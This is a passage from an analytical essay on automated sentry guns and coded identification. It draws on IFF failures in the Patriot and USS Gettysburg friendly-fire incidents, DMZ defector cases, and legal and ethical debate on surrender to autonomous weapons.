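The way a designer combines two factors matters as much as their quality. Suppose the gate uses both the invented voice check, which rejects 2% of friends and accepts 1% of intruders, and a token that rejects 3% of friends and accepts 0.1% of intruders, with independent errors. If a person must pass both, 4.9% of friends fail. That is 49 of the 990 friends in the example, and because nearly all 10 intruders also fail, friends make up 83% of the people at risk. Adding a security check in this way can make a gun considerably more dangerous to its own side. If passing either check is enough, only 0.6 friends fail on average, while the chance of admitting an intruder rises from 1% with the voice check alone to about 1.1%.

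A designer can also combine the evidence from several factors before deciding. If two factors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so a clear face can make up for a faint voice. The Johns Hopkins and MIT team tried this with face images in the NIST evaluation. With unrestricted training data, their error score (lower is better) was 0.366 for voice alone, 0.169 for face alone and 0.087 for both together. The tests used different sets of trials, so the comparison is rough, but Greenberg and colleagues found significant gains from combining voice and face across the whole evaluation. NIST's participants had supplied close-up photographs of themselves, and a camera would capture much less detail from a soldier in a helmet and scarf at night.

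### Leaked, shared and forgotten codes

Even a perfect speech recogniser would accept the correct code from an unauthorised speaker. Saying the code aloud also exposes it each time. The soldier has to speak loudly enough for the gun's microphone, so anyone at the same distance hears the code just as loudly. A hidden recorder could capture it.

A single code shared by a whole garrison is especially likely to leak. If each of 990 people had a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given week, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. Individual codes limit the damage, because a leak compromises only one person's code and the commander can cancel it without changing the others. They also show who the speaker claims to be, so the gun can check the voice against that person's alone instead of everyone enrolled. But a soldier who must state a number and then a personal code has more to remember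 and more to say.

A commander can replace a leaked code in minutes, but Feng and colleagues point out that a voice lasts a lifetime, so a speaker can't replace a stolen voiceprint. Most people's voices are also already on recordings somewhere, so it seems unwise to rely on the voice as the only secret.

Frequent code changes also cause problems. A patrol that left before the change may return with the old word. If the gun accepts both words for a while, an eavesdropper can also keep using the old one during that time. People also forget codes, especially when cold or under fire. If one friend in a hundred forgets the code in the example, false rejections rise from 2% to almost 3%, and friends' share of failed checks rises from two-thirds to three-quarters. A second attempt doesn't help someone who doesn't know the current word.

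Some alarm systems accept a second code that seems to work normally but silently reports that the user is under threat. An automated gun could respond to such a code by holding its fire and alerting an operator, which would help a prisoner held at gunpoint. However, users would have to remember another word, and a recogniser that mistook the normal code for the threat code could report an attack when someone was simply coming home.

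Single-use codes make eavesdropping nearly useless, but they work poorly when recognition is unreliable. If the gun cancels a code after misrecognising it, the soldier needs another for the second attempt. If the code stays valid, anyone who overheard the failed attempt can use it. People are also poor at memorising lists of words that change with every use. A radio that stores the codes and replies automatically, as aircraft have carried since the Second World War, removes the need to memorise them.

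## Coded radio identification of aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which an aircraft replies automatically to a coded radio signal. It is the best-documented case of a weapon system that checks for a code. Military investigators have examined several shootings in which the system registered no valid reply, and their findings are much firmer evidence than anything published about the SGR-A1's password.

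### Question, reply and classification

An interrogator is a radio transmitter that usually works alongside a radar. When the radar detects an object, the interrogator sends a coded question towards it. If the object is a friendly aircraft, a transponder on board answers automatically. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises a British board of inquiry, describes five modes of identification friend or foe (IFF) that can work together or alone. Mode 1 uses an unencrypted code, while Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, use encrypted ones.

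The weapon's computer then classifies the object as a friendly aircraft, an unknown or a particular kind of missile, using the reply (or lack of one), the object's flight path and other characteristics. In the American Patriot air defence system, the crew see these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The classification matters because the rules of engagement, the orders on when a crew may fire, differ by type of target.

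An unencrypted code has the same weakness as a spoken password, since anyone who hears it can repeat it. An encrypted mode never transmits the secret itself. The interrogator and the transponder hold the same secret key, which the military loads beforehand and changes regularly. In simplified form, the interrogator sends a fresh random number *c*, and the transponder uses the key *k* to calculate a reply:

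*r* = F(*k*, *c*)

The interrogator does the same calculation and checks that the two results match. An eavesdropper who records the exchange has the response to a challenge that the interrogator is very unlikely to send again. F is designed so that even a large collection of old challenges and responses doesn't reveal the next response. A spoken password can't offer the same protection because a soldier couldn't do this calculation in his head.

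An enemy can still guess the correct replies. In a simplified example with invented numbers, each reply has ten possible values, so a guess is right 10% of the time and six guesses in a row are all correct one time in a million. But if noise spoils 5% of genuine replies, a friend gets all six through only 74% of the time. Accepting four correct replies out of six would pass 99.8% of friends and about 0.13% of guessers. This tolerance does not help a friend whose power supply has failed, because all six replies are lost.

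Even with encryption, an enemy who captures a working transponder can pass as a friend until the key expires. A valid reply shows what equipment is on board but, like a password, does not show what its user intends.

### What a missing reply means

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because hardly anyone else can produce one, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. An enemy aircraft won't give a valid reply, but neither will an airliner, which has a civil transponder and no military key. A friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder, the wrong settings or an expired key, or its crew may have switched the transponder off to avoid revealing their position. The interrogation signal may never have reached it. The fault can also be on the interrogating side, if the interrogator has no codes loaded or its computers fail to display a reply.

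The likelihood that a silent object is an enemy depends on how many friendly and enemy objects are in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, or roughly 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If 1% of those flights had failed to answer, 410 friendly flights and nine missiles would have been silent, so 98% of the silent objects would have been friendly. The two groups would have been equal in size if the failure rate had been about 0.02%. In its public summary, the board gives no failure rate but concludes that Mode 4 "performed very poorly", as it already had in many training exercises.

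A jet rarely flies like a ballistic missile, so a well-designed system would not treat a failure to reply as sufficient reason to fire. But the board estimated that the 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If every flight had passed every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes.

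Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a simpler argument in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Because the Iraqi air force was grounded, he saw no reason to fire at any aeroplane, whatever its IFF signal. This rule is sensible for anything the system recognises as an aeroplane, but it would not have helped in either of the shootings described below, because the Patriot crews believed they were firing at missiles.

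### The British Tornado, 22 March 2003

A Royal Air Force Tornado, ZG710, was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent and was at almost 18,000 feet when a US Army Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was heading straight for them. They sent an IFF question, received no reply and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about one minute to decide and had followed their rules of engagement.

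Ground staff had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started and found it working. The navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. But investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF question during the mission. They concluded that the equipment had a fault the crew didn't know about, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The coalition had procedures for an aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew couldn't use them without knowing about the failure.

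The battery's Mode 4 IFF interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The board of inquiry judged that this made the accident more likely, but it is hard to tell by how much, because a power failure that disabled the aircraft's Mode 4 may have disabled its Mode 1 as well.

The missing reply would probably have done no harm if the Patriot's classification rules had been stricter. The manufacturer or the army had to define what an anti-radiation missile looks like on radar. The definition in the Patriot computer covered the many types available around the world and was so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

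The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. With a fuller picture, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

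A delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. On a sentry gun with a timed fallback, by contrast, the passing of time triggers the response.

American and British officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news report, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training and airspace planning. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more convincing because, once the transponder failed, the criteria and rules left little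 else to stop the crew from firing.

The review that followed recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF exchange with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure.

### The US Navy F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down an F/A-18C Hornet near Karbala in central Iraq as it returned to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

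US Central Command released a summary of its investigation. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to prepare for launch. Two interceptors were then launched. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds that the centre had wrongly designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. The summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet, so it is unclear whether the jet's IFF was working.

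Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account of the error. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and led the army's study of the human side of the shootings. He writes that electromagnetic interference between radars created a false ballistic missile track, and that the interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to White's aircraft instead. If Hawley is right, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the crew were examining a track that did not come from an aircraft, and an IFF interrogation of that track would have received no reply, just as with a real missile.

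The launch came from a misunderstanding about the operating mode. A crew can run Patriot in approval mode, which the army calls semi-automatic, or in veto mode, which it calls automatic. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. This let the computer stay in automatic mode without being able to fire.

When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the extra safeguard gave his order the effect of an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley says that the director either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

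### The crews' chance to intervene

In principle, a Patriot crew can halt an automatic engagement before launch or abort the missile in flight. Hawley argues that in practice the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence the system. The Tornado's crew depended on operators they did not know, who had one minute to act, one symbol to go on and a poor radio link. An army board of inquiry into the F/A-18 case concluded that there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft, and says that they did what the army had trained them to do.

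The army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system built for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft. Early studies, including Hawley's own, found the mode unsuitable for ordinary air defence because it handled ambiguous objects badly. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the army told units not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed the automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles in time. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning the army about its growing reliance on automation, but it had little effect.

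Training had also narrowed. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an army briefing which admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". A veto is of little use to an operator who cannot judge whether the computer is right. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew becomes "a de facto fully automated system".

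Two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed missiles in the war hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The other nine were against the Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Defense Science Board therefore judged the missile defence a substantial success, but called for more operator control and repairs to Mode 4. It also recorded the reverse error, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

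After the second shooting, the US Air Force increased human control by removing the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain such permission, so the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

The army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. An upgrade under test from 2016 was meant to improve Mode 5 and reduce false tracks, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the same kinds of incident still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

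### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had attacked the ships with drones and missiles that night. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. US Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) records no deaths or major injuries.

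When USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18, the IFF fault was on the ship. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators who found several intermittent failures. Some IFF information on the displays was out of date, Mode 5 replies did not always appear, and the system did not always match IFF replies with tracks from another network. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also dropped out repeatedly. A navy officer said the IFF software problem also affected other ships.

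According to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog essay, the ship's missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any shot and will not fire at a target that answers correctly. If so, the safeguard protects only aircraft whose replies register in the ship's computers. When a reply is missing, the system permits the shot, and the decision falls to people who may not know that anything is wrong.

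According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift of the ship's crew had taken over while the jets were flying back, and nobody had told them about the IFF malfunction. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew also believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. An unknown contact approaching the carrier therefore looked like an attack, and the crew identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

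Despite the broken equipment, investigators concluded that the captain was wrong to shoot given all the information available to him. They cited "multiple data points" that should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. They also found that he had poor awareness of the situation and that his team had failed to help him regain it. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. In its press release, the navy blamed poor joint training, weak backup among the crew and a lack of cohesion, but did not mention IFF.

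The strike group's staff saw the first sign of trouble when their military lawyer noticed friendly tracks where an enemy missile was supposed to be. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles within about a minute, so a faster order might not have helped the two crews, but the ship had also targeted a third jet.

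The captain decided to fire, so this was a failure in approval mode. An operator whose approval is required can still approve an attack based on a wrong classification.

A German warship also fired by mistake at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in the Red Sea in February 2024, according to an article carried by the Brazilian news site Ubiratã Online. The missiles missed because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

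### Kuwait, March 2026

Three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says Kuwaiti air defences "mistakenly shot down" the jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. The Congressional Research Service also lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

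Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles after the American jets appeared on local radar. This later account suggests that a fighter shot them down, rather than the missile battery that "air defences" implies.

No official finding on the IFF equipment is publicly known. The transponders may have failed, or the Kuwaitis may have been unable to interrogate them or may have fired despite a valid reply. The case confirms that allies still shoot down one another's modern aircraft, but it is not yet evidence about automated weapons or coded replies.

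### From aircraft to people on foot

An army could give its soldiers small radio tags that send a sentry gun the same kind of encrypted reply. This would remove the problems of accents, whispers and overheard passwords. The tags would still run out of battery, miss a key change or fail without the wearer noticing. The two safeguards recommended after the Tornado's loss would suit the tags. A soldier could test the tag against a reader when leaving the base, and the tag could buzz if it stopped working. The Gettysburg incident suggests that the gun should also test its own receiver and hold fire if the test fails.

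A gun guarding against people on foot has more time to identify a target than a Patriot battery does. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about nine and a half minutes to cover 800 metres, the SGR-A1's reported range. The Patriot crew had one minute to judge the Tornado. If a person's tag does not reply, a human could take a closer look, unless the person is armed and already within range.

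People on foot don't normally carry transponders, and no army issues its codes to civilians, so a gun can't use radio codes to identify a farmer or refugee. Air defences have shot down even airliners, which have civil transponders and published routes. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines three such cases, from 1988, 2014 and 2020.

Better radios can't make a missing reply good evidence that someone is an enemy, because civilians don't carry tags either. Suppose 40 soldiers with tags, 58 civilians and two enemy fighters approach a gun, and 2% of the tags fail. On average, about 61 people will give no valid reply, and only two of them, or about 3%, will be enemies. If every tag worked, 60 people would still give no valid reply, and the enemies' share would still be about 3%.

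## The countdown and the people who cannot answer

A transponder replies to a coded question in a fraction of a second. A person needs time to hear a spoken challenge, understand it and answer, so a gun that challenges people needs a clock. No published account of the SGR-A1 explains how its clock works, or even shows that it has one. A designer would probably write the procedure as a set of states, with the gun in exactly one of them at any moment:

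| State | What puts the gun in it | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Software classifies a moving object as a person | The gun issues its challenge, or the person leaves |
| Challenged | The loudspeaker starts to demand the code | The demand ends |
| Waiting | The clock starts | A reply arrives, or the time runs out |
| Answered | The microphone picks up a reply | A valid code stands the gun down; an invalid one leads to another challenge or to expiry |
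| Expired | The time runs out without a valid code | The timed fallback |

Small design choices in this scheme can get someone killed. If the countdown starts when the loudspeaker begins its demand, a long demand leaves less time for the reply. If the software discards a garbled word, it treats a soldier who spoke the same as someone who kept quiet. The designer also has to decide whether a correct code still counts when it arrives a second late, and whether a person who turns round and walks away has answered. In the 1987 film *RoboCop*, a robot gives a man 20 seconds to drop his pistol. He drops it, but this doesn't stop the countdown, and the robot shoots him.

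### What silence triggers

The most important choice is what the gun does when the countdown expires, because almost every earlier failure ends there. The software registers a dead microphone, a gust of wind and a forgotten code all as silence. Saini and colleagues' results for heavy noise imply that a three-word code could fail about 80% of the time. At that rate, a gun that fires on expiry would shoot at about four out of five friendly soldiers who answer it, whereas the same failures would be a nuisance if the gun called an operator instead.

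Railways have long used a similar timer. On many trains the driver has to press a pedal or button at intervals, and the brakes come on if he doesn't. A stopped train is usually safe, so the system can brake whether the driver has fainted or is only distracted. A gun has no state that is safe for everyone. Holding fire protects the person approaching, but if he is an attacker, the soldiers behind the gun may be killed.

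A designer can reduce this conflict by making the fallback depend on what the person does as well as on the clock. An operator has much more time to look at someone who stands still and says nothing than at someone who silently keeps advancing with a rifle raised, but a gun that reacts only to silence would treat them the same way.

### How far away the challenge has to begin

Suppose the demand takes two seconds, the person needs one and a half seconds to understand it and one second to speak, and the software needs half a second to process the reply. One attempt then takes five seconds. These figures are invented and fairly optimistic, since they leave no time for hesitation.

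At 1.4 metres per second, a walker covers the last ten metres in about seven seconds. He can answer once, with two seconds to spare. A runner at five metres per second covers the same ground in two seconds and reaches the gun as the loudspeaker finishes its sentence. To leave enough time, the gun has to issue its challenge at a distance of at least:

distance = speed × (number of attempts × 5 seconds + time for a human to look)

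| What the gun allows | Time needed | Distance for a walker | Distance for a runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 seconds | 7 metres | 25 metres |
| Two attempts | 10 seconds | 14 metres | 50 metres |
| Two attempts, then ten seconds for an operator to look | 20 seconds | 28 metres | 100 metres |

A voice from 100 metres away reaches the microphone 20 decibels weaker than the same voice from 10 metres. A bigger loudspeaker can make the gun's challenge louder, but the person replying has no loudspeaker. He may hear the challenge clearly and still be too far away for the gun to detect his answer.

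The ten-metre limit in some descriptions of the SGR-A1 avoids that problem but creates a worse one. Someone walking towards the gun spends more than nine minutes within its reported range before reaching the distance at which the code applies. If the gun is free to fire during that time, the code doesn't protect a friend, who may be dead before he can give it. If the gun holds its fire until ten metres, the delay, rather than the code, protects him. An attacker can shoot at the guard post from several hundred metres away and never come close enough to be challenged.

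### People who fail without being hostile

A deaf person may not know they have been challenged. A wounded soldier may hear the challenge but lack the breath to reply, and an unconscious one can neither hear nor reply. Someone who speaks another language hears a loud voice and has to guess whether it means "stop", "come here" or "go away". A child may run. Frightened adults sometimes freeze, or start talking and can't stop. A defector has never had a code, and a soldier returning from a long patrol may have only the old one.

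A longer countdown helps some of these people. The frightened man may collect himself, and the soldier may remember that the code has changed and radio his post. It doesn't help the deaf person, the foreigner or the defector, who still couldn't answer if they had a minute instead of five seconds. The code only distinguishes people who know it from people who don't, and many of those who don't are harmless. The gun receives the same input from a deaf farmer who never heard the challenge as from an attacker who ignores it.

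More of the people who cannot answer would pass if the gun accepted responses other than a spoken code. Flashing lights and painted signs would warn people who can't hear, and recorded warnings in several languages would reach more foreigners. People could stop, step back or raise empty hands without knowing a code or sharing a language, although an unconscious person could not. In the remaining cases, a human needs to go and look, as South Korean soldiers have been doing.

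### How human guards handled people crossing the Korean border

Some time after three in the morning on 3 July 2025, a South Korean surveillance device detected a North Korean man near the Military Demarcation Line, the border between the two Koreas, which runs through the middle of the DMZ. According to CBS News' *North Korean man avoids military and landmines to cross border*, he stayed mostly still during the day, in an area of dense vegetation and landmines, and the troops waited until night to approach him. *North Korean crossed MDL into South Korea Thursday* (Jung, 2025) adds that he was unarmed and that the soldiers found him in a stream about a metre deep. He asked them, "Who are you?" A sergeant replied that they were South Korean soldiers and would guide him safely, and he went with them.

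The operation took about 20 hours, long enough for a 20-second countdown to run out 3,600 times. The man also reversed the usual roles by challenging the sentry to identify himself.

Soldiers have defected the same way. In August 2024 a North Korean sergeant in uniform walked across the eastern part of the line. The Asia Business Daily's *Did Loudspeakers Toward North Korea Work?* reports that the South Korean military had been tracking him before he crossed, and then guided him in. The military brought in another soldier on the central front in October 2025 after what it called a standard guidance operation, according to The Asia Business Daily. A third soldier crossed in June 2026, which The Korea Times' *NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (2026) counts as the fourth crossing by a North Korean since June 2025, including a civilian rescued from the Han River estuary.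 Each of these soldiers would have been an obvious target for a gun that checks for enemy uniforms and a spoken password.

Other North Korean soldiers cross without meaning to defect. In June 2024 a group of 20 to 30 strayed up to 50 metres over the line while pushing through undergrowth. Daum's *South Korean military believes North's troops 'accidentally' crossed border Sunday* reports that some were armed but most carried tools such as pickaxes. The South Koreans fired warning shots, and the group went back at once. North Korean troops crossed more than 20 times in August 2026, compared with 17 times in all of 2025, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean troops cross MDL more than 20 times in August* (2026). South Korean officials linked the crossings to unfinished fortification work and saw no sign of unusual activity.

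The same article gives the South Korean rules for these encounters. The military has to broadcast a warning when North Korean troops approach the line and fire warning shots when they cross it. These rules resemble the sentry gun's reported sequence, except that the troops can satisfy them by turning round, without knowing a secret word. Khaleej Times' *South Korea fires warning shots after North Korean soldiers crossed demarcation line* (2026) reports that the intruders turned round in one of the August cases.

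Nearly all of this comes from the South Korean military, which has little reason to publicise a crossing it handled badly. There was also no fighting at the time, so the guards could wait. The cases show that on an ordinary night guards can have hours to find out who someone is, but not what the same soldiers would do during an attack.

### The argument from a closed zone

The best defence of firing on people who don't answer relies on the DMZ's fortifications rather than the code. Velez-Green argues that the fortifications keep civilians out, so everyone within range of a gun there can be presumed to be a combatant. He wouldn't put such a weapon on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross illegally are no military threat.

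The numbers partly support him. CBS News' *North Korean soldier crosses border in suspected defection* reports that 236 North Koreans reached the South in 2024. Only a handful of defectors walk across the land border in a typical year. A gun that fired on all of them would kill far fewer people than it would save if it prevented a war.

But a commander also needs to know what share of the people the gun fires on are attackers. The people in the crossings described above were defectors, work parties or patrols, and none of the reports mentions an attack. A gun programmed to treat them as hostile would have been wrong every time. Velez-Green's presumption that they were combatants would often have been correct, since most were soldiers, but that wouldn't have been a good reason to shoot. Machine-gunning 20 men with pickaxes could easily start the fighting that the gun is meant to deter.

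The area is also less empty than he says. Daeseong-dong, a South Korean farming village with fewer than 200 residents, is inside the southern half of the DMZ. More civilians live in villages just south of the zone, where outsiders need a permit to enter. The Korea Times' *N. Korean defector in custody after unauthorized entry* (2026) describes a woman who passed through one of these villages and came within about 200 metres of the fence along the guard posts. A month earlier, another woman had cut through that fence in several places. The guns presumably point north, so a person who gets through the fence from the south ends up in front of them.

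The presumption would be much more accurate during an invasion, when hundreds of attackers might cross at once and defectors would be a small minority. Velez-Green's argument therefore works better for a setting that a commander switches on in an emergency than for one that runs every night. Even in an invasion, some of the attackers might want to surrender.

### Surrendering to a gun

*Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) takes its title from the scene in *RoboCop*. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, and asks whether it could tell when a soldier has surrendered. He argues that surrender saves lives on both sides, because the winners would otherwise have to fight on against people with nothing to lose.

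Sparrow sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't do this, since people can. One practical obstacle is perception. Software that can find a soldier in an image still has to work out whether he has dropped his weapon, left cover and put up his hands. Smoke, fog and poor light make that harder. Sparrow was writing in 2015, and computer vision has improved much since then, so this part of his argument is now dated.

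Sparrow's argument about context has held up better. Surrender signals vary by country and type of unit. A tank crew, for instance, may turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on top of the vehicle. Sparrow therefore treats surrender as a matter of intention. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands. He also intends the enemy to notice, with a signal so clear that missing it would be negligent. If he is sincere, giving that signal turns him from a lawful target into a protected person.

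If a gun always stopped for raised hands, attackers could easily approach it by pretending to surrender, a form of the war crime called perfidy. But if it ignored all surrenders after a false one, it would kill people who meant to surrender. Human soldiers face the same problem and sometimes get it wrong, but Sparrow thinks they are much better than machines at judging what another person intends.

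How good the machine has to be depends on what one thinks soldiers owe to an enemy who surrenders. Sparrow sets out three possible standards. The lowest is the actual record of soldiers in combat, who are sometimes careless. A stricter one is the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. The strictest is close to perfection, because a person who has surrendered has a right never to be attacked and a machine has no obvious upper limit on its performance. Sparrow says that people who judge weapons by their results should accept the lowest standard, because a machine that meets it makes war no worse. Those who think in terms of duties to each individual should demand at least reasonable effort. He doesn't choose between them. On the Korean border, even the lowest standard would be demanding in peacetime, because the guards in the reported cases brought every defector in alive.

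Sparrow also considers giving soldiers a radio beacon that signals surrender. It might work for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but he thinks it wildly implausible that every insurgent would carry one. Unless the weapon could also recognise raised hands, it would have to treat anyone without an active beacon as a target, and a soldier whose beacon broke could not surrender. The access code also protects only people who have been given it in advance, and an army is very unlikely to give it to enemy soldiers who might want to surrender.

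Sparrow thinks that whether the weapon itself must recognise surrender depends on how long it operates after a human releases it. He calls a short interval a tight leash. Someone who fires a torpedo at a ship in plain view can first check that the crew isn't surrendering, and if the crew surrenders while the torpedo is running, the result is a tragedy but not a crime. On a long leash, a weapon may search for hours or months and choose targets that no human has looked at. Sparrow compares this with the debate over mines. He suspects that using such a weapon may break the duty to take reasonable precautions and the ban on ordering that there be no survivors, but he is undecided.

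A sentry gun's bullets arrive within a couple of seconds, but the human decision that matters may come much earlier, depending on the gun's mode. In approval mode, an operator looks at the person just before the gun fires. In veto mode, the decision that matters may be the one to switch the gun on, perhaps weeks before anyone appears. The operator can still intervene, but if he is looking elsewhere when a man raises his hands, only the software can stop the gun from firing.

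### Wood's defence of autonomous weapons

Wood (2026) rejects much of this in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that the law protects an enemy who *clearly expresses* an intention to surrender and never requires soldiers to guess what he is thinking. The person surrendering must make this intention clear, which he can do by putting down his weapon and raising his hands, showing a white flag or saying that he gives up. Wood writes that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands, and that some weapons already do so.

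He is right that this makes the task easier than Sparrow suggests. A gun can stop for raised hands without judging whether the surrender is sincere, and if the man then reaches for a rifle, he loses his protection. But no public source shows how often the SGR-A1's software recognizes raised hands correctly at night, in rain or through bushes.

Wood argues more broadly that the duty to distinguish lawful targets from protected people applies to attacks and to the humans who order them. Rifles and bombs can't tell anyone apart, yet they are lawful if soldiers use them carefully. In his main example, an attacker can destroy a headquarters with a guided bomb or send in a small autonomous drone. The bomb would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians. The drone would kill the soldiers but also perhaps three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone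 receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the drone.

The example is persuasive because the alternative in it is much worse. At a guard post, though, the alternative to the gun is usually a soldier or an operator with a camera, and in the Korean cases humans did very well. An army could still argue that a gun keeps its own soldiers out of danger, but it couldn't claim that the gun saves civilians a guard would have killed.

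Wood's account also gives little support to a gun that fires when someone doesn't answer. He writes that when soldiers can't tell fighters from civilians, they often have to hold their fire until someone does something violent or otherwise takes a direct part in the fighting. A person who only fails to say a password has done neither. Wood's account would allow a gun to fire at a man who is shooting at the guard post, whether or not he knows the code.

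Wounded people raise a harder issue. Wood argues that the law judges soldiers on the information reasonably available to them, so infantry clearing a trench must meet a higher standard than a pilot flying over it at high speed. A fixed gun with zoom cameras trained on a crawling man for several minutes seems closer to the infantry. But an army could reduce what it knows by fitting cheaper cameras or leaving the screens unattended, and the standard would be perverse if that also reduced the army's duty to him. Wood answers that a weapon's limits restrict where a commander may use it, so the duty still applies, but at the earlier point when the commander decides where to use the weapon.

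### Rules for war and rules for policing

The main treaty on these questions in war is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Both Koreas are parties to it. Article 50 requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when they are in doubt. Setting a gun to fire when nobody answers reverses this rule, because it makes a lack of information grounds for attack. An army could fairly argue that there is no real doubt about a man in enemy uniform deep inside a military zone, but that argument doesn't cover a figure on a thermal camera whose clothes nobody can make out.

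Article 41 forbids attacks on people who are out of the fight. It covers prisoners, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. The ban applies when the attacker recognises, or *should* recognise, that someone is in that position. An army therefore can't excuse an attack just by saying that its software failed to detect a surrender.

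In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan (2018) derives a three-part test for surrender from state practice. The person must clearly show by a positive act that he is giving up, the other side must reasonably be able to discern this in the circumstances, and he must submit unconditionally to his captor's authority. The last part is awkward to apply to a sentry gun, which can't search a man or lead him away, and Sparrow notes that people who surrender to a machine might later pick up their weapons again. But Buchan points out that the law obliges soldiers only to refrain from attacking someone who surrenders, not to take him prisoner. Holding the gun's fire until guards arrive can meet that obligation.

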